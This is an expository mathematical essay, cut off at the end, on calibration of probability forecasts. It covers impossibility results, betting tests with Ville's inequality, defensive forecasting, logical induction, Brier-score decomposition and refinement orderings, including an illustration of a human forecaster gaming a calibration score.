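A forecaster could avoid Dawid's dilemma if his credences took account of his past errors from the start, so that he would be calibrated whatever the weather did. Dawid doubted that coherent credences like these could exist, but didn't rule them out. Oakes proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that they cannot.

Oakes describes weather that would make any forecaster miscalibrated, because the chance of rain depends on the forecast. When the forecast is *x*, the chance of rain is *x* + 1/2 if *x* is at most 1/2, and 1 − *x* if it is higher. After a forecast of 0.3 the chance of rain is 0.8, and after a forecast of 0.9 it is 0.1. The forecast never equals the chance of rain. If the forecaster announces 0.3 on infinitely many days, it will almost certainly rain on 80 percent of them.

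In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot uses an even simpler rule, under which it rains if and only if the forecast is below 0.5. This rule also defeats a forecaster who never announces the same number twice. Every forecast below 0.5 is too low by more than 0.5, and every other forecast is too high by at least 0.5, so he is miscalibrated when we check the two groups separately.

The weather doesn't need to respond to anyone. Because a forecaster's credences determine what he will announce after any record, we can work out the sequence that defeats him in advance. For the forecaster who uses (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2), Belot's rule gives this:

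| Day | Wet days so far | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | Dry |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | Rain |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | Dry |
| 4 | 1 | 2/5 | Rain |
| 5 | 2 | 1/2 | Dry |
| 6 | 2 | 3/7 | Rain |

Wet and dry days alternate. Over all days, the forecaster is calibrated, because his forecasts approach 1/2 and half the days are wet. But he announces 1/2 on every dry day and less than 1/2 on every wet day. A forecaster who considered alternation a serious possibility would soon predict this sequence perfectly, but his forecasts would fail on some other sequence.

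In 1985, Mark Schervish showed that every forecaster fails on uncountably many sequences, too many to put even in an infinite list. A single bad sequence for each forecaster might not have mattered. Dawid replied that the sequences a forecaster fails on must still be sparse in some sense. Some of them are sequences on which every forecaster whose predictions a computer could calculate fails, and each such forecaster, if coherent, gives that group a probability of zero.

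Belot strengthened Schervish's result by showing that failure to be calibrated is typical in the topological sense. For any forecaster, the infinite weather records on which he is calibrated form a meagre, or topologically negligible, set. A set is meagre if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. A set of records is nowhere dense if, however a record begins, we can continue it for a finite time so that no record with that beginning belongs to the set.

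His proof uses a game in which two players take turns adding days to a weather record, as many as they like each turn. The first player wants the forecaster to be calibrated, and the second wants him to be miscalibrated. On her turn, the second player adds a wet day whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and a dry day otherwise, until the average error on either the low or the high forecasts is at least 0.25.

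Suppose the first player has written 1,000 days with low forecasts and an average error of zero. If the forecasts stay low, the second player can move the average well away from zero by writing 1,000 wet days, since each has an error of more than 0.5. If the forecaster responds by raising his forecasts, she switches to dry days. This may take longer, but it always works. The first player can bring the average back to zero on his next turn, but she can then move it away again. This happens infinitely often, so the average error never settles at zero. A theorem about such games states that a set is meagre exactly when the second player can always win in this way.

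Belot concludes that a coherent forecaster must be certain of success even though he knows that failure is typical. But "typical" here is a topological term, and a typical outcome can have probability 0. Suppose a fair coin determines the weather each day, and a forecaster always announces 0.5. The records on which he is calibrated form a meagre (topologically small) set, but the probability of getting one of them is 1.

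The topological sense of "typical" also has strange consequences as a guide to belief. The second player could instead add enough wet days to bring the frequency of rain above 0.9, then on her next turn enough dry days to bring it below 0.1, and so on forever. So in a typical record, the frequency of rain never converges. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues object in this way to a related argument of Belot's. They say his topological conditions are self-defeating, because they require extreme credences about matters such as long-run frequencies before any evidence is in. A farmer who followed them would have to be sure, before seeing any weather, that rain has no long-run frequency. Cisewski and colleagues propose that modesty should mean letting new facts resolve disputes between rival opinions.

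Their objection makes the word "typical" much less persuasive, but it doesn't affect Oakes's result. No credences are calibrated on every sequence, so a forecaster can be certain that he will be calibrated only if he has ruled some sequences out. Schervish thought this was no cause for alarm. In a comment on Oakes, quoted in a forum thread titled *Difference of calibration and forecast with examples*, he says that the purpose of induction is to learn what we can from what nature has done, not to eventually be able to determine what it will do next.

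### Choosing between coherent forecasters

Savage's postulates allow one farmer to give rain a probability of 0.9 every day and another to give it 0.1. If neither would change her probability whatever the weather did, each is sure that her own forecasts will be calibrated. In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld concluded that, for forecasters who receive feedback, long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another, since every coherent forecaster is almost sure that his own forecasts will be calibrated.

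This is clearly right before any weather has been observed. Every coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated, so that expectation is no reason to trust one forecaster over another. With an infinite record, however, we could tell the two farmers apart. If it rained on 10 percent of days, only the second would be calibrated, and if it rained on 20 percent, neither would be.

Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proves that if two sequences of forecasts both meet his criterion of calibration, they must eventually agree. Suppose one forecaster's probability of rain is higher than the other's by at least 0.1 on infinitely many days. We can select those days in advance, because both forecasts are available the evening before. The two average forecasts on these days differ by at least 0.1, so the proportion of wet days cannot match both. If two forecasters go on disagreeing,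 therefore, at most one of them can meet the criterion, even though each is certain that he will meet it.

Dawid suggests that we could treat the agreed forecasts as the objectively correct probabilities for that sequence of weather. These probabilities would depend on the information available. Someone who knew only the past weather might correctly settle on 0.2, while someone with enough data about the atmosphere might correctly announce 0 or 1 every day. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, adds that no computer program can find these probabilities for every sequence, and that for some sequences no forecasts pass every test a computer could carry out.

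*The calibration question* (1984) takes the more radical view that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any event. It proposes defining calibration as a feature of a person's whole body of opinion, which makes every coherent person well calibrated. A person with a bad record may blame luck, but must weigh that against the possibility that she knew too little. This advice is sensible, but the definition can't help her decide whether she was unlucky or knew too little, because every coherent person satisfies it, including the farmer who announced 0.9 through 80 dry days.

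In his 2004 article, Dawid uses calibration to refute probabilistic theories, following the philosopher Karl Popper's view that it must be possible to prove a scientific theory wrong. If a theory gives probability one to an event specified in advance, and the event doesn't happen, we should reject the theory. A theory gives probability one to its own forecasts being calibrated, so we should reject it if they aren't. The same test applies to a person's credences. But Dawid concedes that the test would typically require infinitely many observations. When Vovk and Shafer asked him about this, he called the exact test "completely unachievable" and said he hadn't really meant probability one.

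In his 1982 paper, he had already proposed a more practical approach, choosing in advance an event the forecaster considers extremely improbable, such as very poor calibration over a long record, and doubting the forecaster's credences if it occurs. For the forecaster in Pratt's example, the probability that at least 80 of the next 100 temperatures will be higher than the figures he names is less than one in a billion.

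## Repeated bets against a miscalibrated forecaster

Dawid's practical test requires us to choose an improbable event, and usually the number of days to count, before the record begins. A series of bets can test a forecaster without fixing the number of days. Each evening the forecaster announces a price for a rain ticket. An opponent who has seen all the forecaster's earlier prices and the weather that followed then decides what to buy.

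A Dutch book has to cost the forecaster money in every possible world, so nobody can make one against a coherent forecaster. The learning opponent might lose, but to profit he needs only a pattern in her errors that persists in the actual world, such as rain on half the days for which she announces a 0.7 chance of rain.

### How the opponent's money grows

Suppose the forecaster announces a 0.7 probability of rain on each of 100 days. She sells rain tickets for $0.70 and no-rain tickets for $0.30, and a winning ticket pays $1. Her prices add up to $1, so she is coherent. The opponent starts with $1, thinks rain and no rain are equally likely, and spends half his money on each kind of ticket every evening.

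Fifty cents buys 0.71 of a rain ticket or 1.67 no-rain tickets, so his first dollar becomes $0.71 if it rains and $1.67 if it doesn't. Each outcome multiplies his money by his own probability for it divided by hers. One wet day and one dry day together multiply it by

(0.5/0.7) × (0.5/0.3) = 0.25/0.21 ≈ 1.19.

If it rains on 50 of the 100 days, he ends with (0.25/0.21)⁵⁰ dollars, or about $6,100, whatever the order of the wet and dry days.

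| Wet days out of 100 | Opponent's final money |
|---|---|
| 50 | $6,100 |
| 55 | $88 |
| 60 | $1.28 |
| 70 | $0.0003 |

If her forecasts are right, he loses almost everything.

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains why he should divide his money this way. If his probability of 0.5 is correct, this division maximises the expected logarithm of his money at her prices, which makes his money grow fastest over many bets. John Kelly popularised this rule in 1956. An opponent who maximised his expected money instead would spend it all on no-rain tickets, which cost $0.30 and are worth $0.50 to him, and would go bankrupt on the first wet day.

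The opponent doesn't need to know the frequency of rain in advance. He can estimate it with the earlier rule, (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *r* wet days in *n*, and divide his money accordingly. With 50 wet days in 100, he ends with about $760, roughly an eighth of what he would have had if he had known the frequency. He shouldn't use the raw frequency *r*/*n*, because after a dry first day it would be zero and he would stake everything on a second dry day.

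He can even profit without assuming that the weather is random. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) uses a strategy from Cutkosky and Orabona that adjusts the stake as the errors accumulate. If the errors average 0.2 over *n* days, the strategy guarantees at least e^(0.005*n*)/*n* dollars, whatever the order of the outcomes. This minimum is about $1,090 after 3,000 days but only about two cents after 100.

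An opponent can also exploit a forecaster who passes the usual test of calibration. In the earlier Markov example, the forecasts settled at 0.2, but it rained on 60 percent of days after rain. An opponent who bets only on days after rain, using a probability of 0.6 for rain, triples his money when it rains and halves it when it doesn't. After 20 such bets, with rain on 12 of the days, he has more than $2,000.

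### Ville's inequality

To count these gains as evidence, we need to know how likely they were if the forecaster's probabilities were right. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved an upper limit in 1939. Suppose an opponent starts with one dollar, makes only bets that are fair by the forecaster's probabilities, and can never lose more than he has. Then, by her probabilities, the chance that his money ever reaches *C* dollars is at most 1/*C*.

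To see why, suppose he stops betting as soon as he has *C* dollars. Every bet was fair, so on any later day his expected money is still one dollar. He can't have a negative amount, so if the probability that he had reached *C* were greater than 1/*C*, his expected money would be greater than *C* × 1/*C* = 1.

So according to the forecaster's own credences, the opponent had at most a 1 in 6,100 chance of ever making $6,100. Either something very improbable happened or her credences were wrong. This conclusion doesn't require real bets. Even if she refuses to trade, as the farmer could refuse a Dutch book, we can calculate what the opponent would have won.

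Because the inequality holds for every day at once, the opponent may look at his winnings whenever he likes and stop when he is ahead. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this, although people often do it. Ramdas and colleagues cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56 percent admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

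The opponent must choose his strategy before he sees the outcomes. Suppose 1,000 opponents start with a dollar each, one ends with $6,100 and the rest go broke. Together they have multiplied their money by only 6.1. If the forecaster's probabilities are correct, the chance of a gain that large is at most about 1 in 6, by Ville's inequality. If we looked only at the winner, we would greatly exaggerate the evidence against the forecaster.

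The 6,100 in $6,100 is also a ratio of probabilities, since a record with 50 wet days is about 6,100 times as probable if the chance of rain is 0.5 as if it is 0.7. By Bayes' rule, a listener who began with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of 0.7 should end with odds of 61 to 1 against it. If the forecaster was certain of 0.7, she still faces Dawid's dilemma and can't coherently change her mind.

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) developed tests of this kind in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* and applied them to weather forecasts. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) uses Ville's inequality to compare models in neuroscience, with the odds coming from one model and the bets against them from another.

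### Defensive forecasting

If an opponent's winnings are evidence against a forecaster, she might try to choose forecasts that leave him nothing to win. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer proved in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005) that she can do this if she knows his betting rule for the day and the rule is continuous, so that a small change in her forecast makes only a small change in his bet.

Let *S*(*p*) be the number of rain tickets he will buy at price *p*, with a negative number meaning that he sells. The forecaster sees his whole rule before announcing a price. If *S*(*p*) is zero at some price, she announces that price and he makes no bet. If *S* is continuous and never zero, he either buys at every price or sells at every price. If he always buys, she announces 1, and he pays a dollar for each ticket, which can't return more than that. If he always sells, she announces 0, and he receives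 nothing for the tickets. His money therefore never increases, whatever the weather.

*Predictions as statements and decisions* gives a more general form that also covers outcomes such as tomorrow's temperature. Takemura first obtained this form in 2004.

We can use this result to produce calibrated forecasts by imagining an opponent who looks for miscalibration. For each possible forecast, he sets aside some money to bet that past errors on similar forecasts will continue. A forecaster who defends herself against him will be approximately calibrated. In a simplified version, she looks for a forecast at which her errors on similar past forecasts cancel out, giving more weight to the most similar ones.

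Vovk and colleagues compared this method with a version of the (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) rule. The two sets of forecasts were almost indistinguishable on 1,000 random outcomes with a probability of 0.5. The researchers then added 1,000 zeros, followed by 1,000 ones. The defensive forecasts fell fairly quickly during the zeros, then started to rise when the ones began, but paused around 0.5. The simpler rule gives equal weight to every past outcome, so its forecast would still have been about 0.25 after the zeros.

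This doesn't contradict the proof that every forecaster can be defeated by some sequence of weather. If it rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, the defensive forecasts approach 0.5, and bets under a continuous rule can't differ much between 0.4999 and 0.5001. An opponent who could distinguish the two perfectly would still win. To stop him, the forecaster has to choose her forecasts partly at random, as Foster and Vohra did in a 1998 theorem on calibration. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk 2007) derives the random method from the continuous one by smoothing the opponent's bets.

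A forecaster may be able to pass such a test without any insight into the weather. Perdomo and Recht (*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, 2025) consider a test that compares only the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. A forecaster passes it by announcing 0 on the first day, then 1 after each wet day and 0 after each dry one. Her forecasts are the outcomes delayed by a day, so after *T* days the two averages differ by at most 1/*T*.

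Perdomo and Recht also give bounds for more demanding tests. Suppose the forecaster guards against *k* patterns, each of which is either present or absent on a given day. After *T* days, her errors on the days with any one pattern add up to at most √(*kT*). With two patterns and 10,000 days, this limit is about 141. If one pattern is rain the day before, and it rained before 2,000 of the days, her average error on those days is at most about 0.07. With 100 patterns, the limit rises to 1,000. For a pattern present on one day in ten, this allows an average error of 1, the largest possible, so there is no guarantee. A forecaster who guards against many patterns therefore needs a much longer record.

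### Logical induction

The learning opponent also lets us relax the demand that a coherent person be certain of every logical truth, including facts about digits of π that she has never calculated. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the Dutch book with a market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if it is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, a reasoner posts a price for every sentence, while a slow process of deduction adds to a list of proved theorems. Traders buy and sell at the posted prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute his strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. His trades must also depend continuously on the prices.

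A trader exploits the market if his possible losses are limited but his possible gains are not. We calculate these gains and losses by valuing his holdings each day in every possible world consistent with what has been proved by then. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy a share every day. He risks 50 cents a day until the proof appears, and then gains 50 cents a day without end. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit.

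Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can generate such prices for any computable process of deduction. They list all the efficiently computable traders, give each a series of limited budgets, and combine them into one large trader, with less weight on those later in the list. On day *n*, the program searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Such prices exist because the trades vary continuously with the prices, as in defensive forecasting. The combined trader's total gains therefore stay below one dollar. If any trader on the list could gain without limit, the combined trader could too, so no trader on the list can.

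Their coherence theorem assumes that the mathematical theory is consistent and that deduction eventually rules out exactly the worlds that conflict with the theory. The price of every sentence then converges, and the limiting prices are coherent. Theorems have a limiting price of 1, and sentences the theory refutes have a limiting price of 0. If the theory proves that two sentences can't both be true, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices. The proof repeats the three-bet Dutch book for the addition law. If the limiting prices broke this law, a trader could wait until prices were close to their limits and the relevant proof had appeared, then make the same profitable trade every day.

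The calibration theorem concerns an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, each of which the theory either proves or refutes. We choose an interval between two rational numbers *a* and *b*, and weight the *n*th sentence by its price on day *n*. A sentence has full weight if its price is inside the interval by at least a small margin, less weight if it is closer to an end, and none if it is outside. The margins may vary from day to day, provided they are positive rational numbers and efficiently computable. If the weights add up to infinity, the weighted proportion of true sentences has a limit point between *a* and *b* inclusive, meaning that it gets arbitrarily close to some number in that range infinitely often. If the proportion converges, its limit is in that range.

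This result concerns which sentences are true, whereas Dawid's theorem concerns what the forecaster expects. But it allows long periods of poor calibration. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where every sentence in a group is true if a certain remote digit of π is even. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of 0.5. If every sentence in a group of a billion is true, nearly all the sentences she has given 0.5 so far will be true, and the next group may reverse this.

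As in Dawid's theorem, feedback gives a stronger result. The weighted average difference between price and truth goes to zero if three conditions hold. First, the sentences' weights, each from 0 to 1, add up to infinity and are set by an efficiently computable rule that depends continuously on the prices so far. Second, all the sentences with positive weight fall on an increasing series of days *f*(1), *f*(2), and so on, where *f*(*n*) is greater than *n* and can be computed in time polynomial in *f*(*n*). Third, a computer can determine whether the theory proves the sentence for day *f*(*n*) in a time at most proportional to *f*(*n* + 1), roughly by the time the next sentence is due.

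If a fraction *p* of the sentences in a sequence are true, and no weighting of this kind picks out a subsequence with a different frequency, the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* must itself converge to *p*. For example, if no efficient method can predict certain remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1. Otherwise a trader could profit much as the opponent did from the forecasts of 0.7. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) argues that we should generally expect a logical inductor to reason well because, if its prices never came to reflect a pattern that an efficient method can find, a trader could use the pattern to exploit it.

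### Short records, single decisions and hidden patterns

None of the theorems about logical inductors guarantees good prices by any particular date. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days, so its prices for the first million days could be absurd. We also can't calculate how long to wait. They prove that, for any theory that can describe computer programs, no computable function gives, for each theorem, a day after which its price will stay within a chosen distance of 1. They say logical inductors are not meant for practical use. Defensive forecasting is much better in this respect because its bounds apply after any number of days. But those bounds limit errors in the record so far, and a farmer can't use them to judge how far to trust tomorrow's forecast.

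The method is also of little use for a single decision. Suppose a farmer must decide once whether to sell her land, and she relies on a forecast that gives a drought a probability of 0.7. An opponent who stakes everything against the drought can multiply his money by at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, which is weak evidence against the forecast. If the forecast had been 0.999, he could have multiplied it by 1,000. A single outcome can therefore discredit an extreme forecast but not a moderate one, even if the moderate forecast was badly reasoned.

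Finally, a forecaster may have avoided losing bets only because her opponents aren't clever enough. Someone who could calculate remote digits of π would beat a price of 0.1 on each possible value of a digit, but a logical inductor has to withstand only traders whose strategies can be computed efficiently. Similarly, a forecaster's neighbours may not have noticed that it rains on 40 percent of the days for which she announces a 0.05 chance of rain, so they won't take any money from her. A farmer who relies on her forecasts may still lose money by leaving hay out in the rain.

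## Why a calibrated forecaster can be uninformative

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without telling anyone anything useful about tomorrow. Suppose it rains on 20 of 100 days, and forecaster A announces a 0.2 chance of rain each day. A is a base-rate forecaster, meaning he always announces the overall frequency of rain. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call such a forecaster "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows that frequency.

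Forecaster B looks at the sky first. He announces 0.6 on 20 of the days, and it rains on 12 of them. On the other 80 days he announces 0.1, and it rains on 8. B is calibrated too, but he separates wetter days from drier ones. Forecaster C sorts the days into the same two groups as B but exaggerates, announcing 0.9 for the first and 0 for the second.

A's Brier score is 0.16, B's is 0.12 and C's is 0.146. Lower is better, so C beats A, although A is calibrated and C is not.

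### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy divided the Brier score into three parts, which explain this ranking:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

We first group the days by forecast. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain in its group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency of rain and the base rate. Both averages weight each group by its share of the days. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the weather. Here it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

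C's miscalibration is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.6)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.026. His resolution is 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.04, the same as B's.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.026 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.146 |

The formula follows from grouping the days by forecast. If it rains with frequency *r* on the days with forecast *f*, the average score in that group is *r*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *r*)*f*², which equals (*f* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*). The first term is the group's miscalibration. The second is the variation in the weather within the group, which remains even if the forecaster announces exactly *r*. Averaged over the groups, this variation equals the uncertainty minus the resolution.

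C beats A because his resolution is greater than his miscalibration. If he had announced 1 and 0 instead of 0.9 and 0, his miscalibration would have been 0.04, and he would only have tied with A.

Miscalibration is also much easier to correct than poor resolution. A farmer who has kept C's record can read his 0.9 as 0.6 and his 0 as 0.1, which gives her B's forecasts. She can't improve A's forecasts this way, because he gives the same one every day. Zhu and Ebert write in a guide to forecast verification that statistical correction can always improve reliability, their term for calibration, but not resolution. Resolution doesn't depend on which numbers the forecaster uses. Someone who announced 0.1 for B's wetter group and 0.6 for the drier one would have a bad Brier score of 0.37, but a listener who noticed the reversal could learn as much from him as from B.

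High resolution is evidence of a forecaster's knowledge only if the groups are large. If he announces 100 different numbers on 100 days, each group contains one day, and its frequency of rain is 0 or 1. His resolution is then 0.16, the highest possible, even if he chose the numbers at random.

Seidenfeld's *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* reports that in Chicago, announcing the base rate scored 0.16, while working forecasters scored about 0.13. Miscalibration can't be negative, so the forecasters' resolution was at least 0.03. They knew something about the weather beyond the base rate, which a score for calibration alone would not have measured.

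### When one forecaster is better for every user

B seems more informative than A for any purpose. DeGroot and Fienberg made this precise with what they call refinement. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if we could imitate the second by listening to the first and adding randomness, without looking at the weather.

For example, we could toss a coin every day, repeat B's forecast if it lands heads, and announce 0.2 if it lands tails. In 100 days we would on average announce 0.6 on 10 days, 6 of them wet; 0.1 on 40 days, 4 of them wet; and 0.2 on 50 days, 10 of them wet. These forecasts are calibrated but less refined than B's.

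In general, let *v*(*x*) be the share of days on which the first forecaster announces *x*, and *w*(*y*) the share on which the second announces *y*. The first is at least as refined if there are probabilities *h*(*y*|*x*) of announcing *y* after hearing *x* such that, for every *y*,

Σ *h*(*y*|*x*) *v*(*x*) = *w*(*y*) and Σ *h*(*y*|*x*) *x* *v*(*x*) = *y* *w*(*y*),

where both sums are over *x*. The first equation ensures that the imitation uses each forecast as often as the second forecaster does. The second ensures that it is calibrated.

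A farmer who hears the more refined forecaster can never be worse off on average, whatever her costs, because she could produce the other's forecasts from the ones she hears and act on those. The converse is also true. If a farmer trusts a calibrated forecast of *x* and protection costs *c*, her expected loss is the smaller of *x* and *c*. DeGroot and Fienberg prove that refinement is equivalent to a condition which, in these terms, means that her average loss is no greater with the first forecaster than with the second, at any value of *c*. So if the first is not at least as refined as the second, there is some value of *c* at which a farmer would do better with the second.

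For calibrated forecasters, refinement is the same as an ordering that the statistician David Blackwell devised in the early 1950s to compare experiments. Blackwell's ordering also applies to uncalibrated forecasters. It ranks B and C equally because we can convert either one's forecasts into the other's. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends Murphy's division to proper scores in general and shows that being better informed in this sense improves the resolution term.

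The base-rate forecaster is the least refined calibrated forecaster, and the most refined announces only 0 or 1 and is always right. Many forecasters between these extremes can't be ranked. Suppose forecaster D announces 0 on 50 days, all of them dry, and 0.4 on the other 50, of which 20 are wet. He is calibrated, and his resolution is 0.04, so his Brier score is 0.12, the same as B's. But a farmer whose protection costs 0.1 should prefer D, because he identifies 50 days when she can safely do without it. B's lowest forecast is 0.1, so he never gives her a reason to save the money. A farmer whose protection costs 0.5 should prefer B, because D's highest forecast is too low to make her protect the hay.

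Any strictly proper score ranks all calibrated forecasters and always puts a more refined forecaster ahead of a less refined one. When neither is more refined than the other, the ranking depends on which score we choose, just as it depends on the farmer's costs.

DeGroot and Fienberg also considered whether a listener could improve on two calibrated forecasters by combining them. Choosing between them at random each day produces calibrated forecasts, but these can't be more refined than both forecasters' own. Averaging their forecasts can destroy calibration. If we average A's forecasts with those of a forecaster who is always right, we announce 0.6 on every wet day and 0.1 on every dry day. B uses the same numbers, but here they are badly miscalibrated, since it rains on all the 0.6 days and none of the others. The average still has a Brier score of 0.04, far better than B's.

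### Gaming a calibration score

If an employer pays a forecaster for calibration alone, the forecaster may do better by lying. Suppose the employer will calculate miscalibration at the end of a 30-day month. After 29 days, the forecaster has announced a probability of rain of 0 on 20 days, all of them dry, and 0.8 on 9 days, 8 of them wet. That evening, he is certain that the next day will be dry.

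If he honestly announces 0, the frequency of rain on the days he announced 0.8 stays at 8/9, slightly above 0.8. His miscalibration is then 0.3 × (8/9 − 0.8)², or about 0.002. If he announces 0.8 and the day is dry, as he expects, it will have rained on exactly 8 of the 10 days he announced 0.8, and his miscalibration will be zero. He therefore gets a perfect calibration score by announcing an 80 percent chance of rain when he is sure it will stay dry.

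Lying would worsen the forecaster's Brier score from 0.032 to 0.053, because it would put a day he knew would be dry into a group of mostly wet ones. The lie would improve his calibration only by making his groups less informative.

Earlier in the month, he could have hoped that more honest forecasts of 0.8 would bring the frequency back to 0.8. On the last day, only a deliberate error can do that, and he knows which error to make.

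### Calibration without any knowledge of the weather

A forecaster who uses a similar trick every day can be calibrated on any sequence of weather, even if he knows nothing about the weather. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) describe forecasting as a game in which Nature chooses the weather and the forecaster chooses a method. Oakes had shown that any method without randomness will be miscalibrated on some sequence of weather. But by choosing his forecasts partly at random, the forecaster can bring them as close as he likes to the observed frequencies, whatever Nature does.

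*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof, which Hart first suggested in 1995. In it, an opponent called the rainmaker decides each day whether it will rain. He can see all past weather and forecasts, and may also choose at random. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, he could work out the chance of rain every evening and announce it, rounded to the nearest of *N* permitted forecasts. Rounding adds an error of at most 1/(2*N*). Chance variation in the weather adds an expected error of at most ½√(*N*/*T*) over *T* days, which equals 1/(2*N*) when *T* is *N*³. The forecaster's expected average error after *N*³ days would therefore be at most 1/*N*.

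The forecaster doesn't know the rainmaker's strategy, but John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that he doesn't need to. The theorem covers games between two players who each have finitely many options and may choose among them at random. If the forecaster has a good enough reply to every strategy of the rainmaker, he also has a single strategy that is good enough against all of them. So some random method guarantees an expected average error of at most 0.1 after 1,000 days, or 0.01 after a million.

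Hart points out that this kind of inference usually fails. For example, every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of all children. He reports that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the technical report.

The minimax proof shows that a method exists but doesn't construct one. Foster and Hart (2021) give a simple one in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*. For each permitted forecast, the forecaster tracks the gap between the number of wet days that followed it and the number it implied. If some forecast has a gap of zero, he announces it. Otherwise, he finds two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one has been followed by too much rain and the higher one by too little. Such a pair must exist, because it can't rain less often than a forecast of 0 implies, or more often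 than a forecast of 1 implies. He then chooses between the two at random, giving more probability to the one with the smaller gap.

Suppose there have been 4 more wet days than expected after forecasts of 0.3 and 2 fewer than expected after forecasts of 0.4. The forecaster now announces 0.3 with probability 1/3 and 0.4 with probability 2/3. We can measure his overall error by summing the squares of these gaps. The expected increase in this sum is 0.67 if it rains and 0.40 if it stays dry. If he had announced 0.3 for certain and it had rained, the gap would have grown from 4 to 4.7 and the sum would have risen by 6.09. Balancing the two gaps keeps the expected increase small whether or not it rains. With forecasts in multiples of 0.1, a slightly different version of this method guarantees a long-run average error of no more than 0.05.

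Foster and Hart suggest calling this "backcasting", because the forecaster only corrects the calibration of his past record and predicts nothing. Since the method is so simple, they think we shouldn't be surprised that many election forecasters and prediction markets are well calibrated, though they don't suggest that anyone follows it consciously.

Randomising between two close forecasts is enough because the weather that defeats a predictable forecaster depends on small differences in the forecast. Under Belot's rule, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. If the weather is fixed before the forecaster chooses at random between 0.4 and 0.5, it can't depend on which one is chosen.

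This protection disappears when someone who controls the event can see the forecast first. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of an agent who sees the published forecast and then applies the same rule to an event he controls. A strike or a bank run might depend on forecasts, though rain doesn't. Foster and Hart solve this by relaxing the standard to what they call continuous calibration, which pools nearby forecasts gradually instead of treating 0.69 and 0.70 as unrelated. The forecaster can meet this standard without randomising, and can publish his forecasts before anyone acts.

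### Stricter tests

Testing a forecaster on selected days, as Dawid proposed, can expose his ignorance, but only if we select the right days. In *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice* (2011), Foster and Vohra consider weather that repeats two dry days and two wet days forever. A forecaster who always announces a 0.5 chance of rain is calibrated over all days, and also over odd days and even days separately. But he fails on the days that follow two dry days, which are all wet.

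But an ignorant forecaster can prepare for such tests too. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that for any list of rules for selecting days, even an infinite one, some randomized forecasting method passes the calibration test on every selection in the long run. The list can include every rule that a computer could follow.

Another theorem, by the economist Alvaro Sandroni, covers any test that passes or fails a forecaster after a fixed number of days. A test is fair to experts if a forecaster who announces the true probabilities has at least a 95 percent chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Sandroni's theorem says that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can have at least the same chance of passing such a test, whatever the weather. Because the proof again uses a minimax theorem, it only has to show that the forecaster could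 do this if he knew how the weather would be determined, even if by a lottery. He could, by calculating the resulting probabilities and announcing them. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because a random choice among fair tests is itself a fair test.

A good record can still be evidence of knowledge, because these results concern only whether a single forecaster passes or fails a test. No method can guarantee a low Brier score on every sequence. If a fair coin determines the weather, even a forecaster who knows this can expect no better than 0.25. We therefore have to compare forecasters on the same days. An ignorant forecaster can guarantee that he is as well calibrated as B, but not that he will match B's Brier score of 0.12. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, also conclude that we should test experts by their Brier scores and not by calibration alone.

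### Calibeating

An expert who used one of these random methods would gain calibration but waste what he knows about the weather. Foster and Hart show that he can gain calibration and still use that knowledge. They define calibeating as beating a forecaster's Brier score by at least his miscalibration. For C, this means lowering his score from 0.146 to 0.12 or less.

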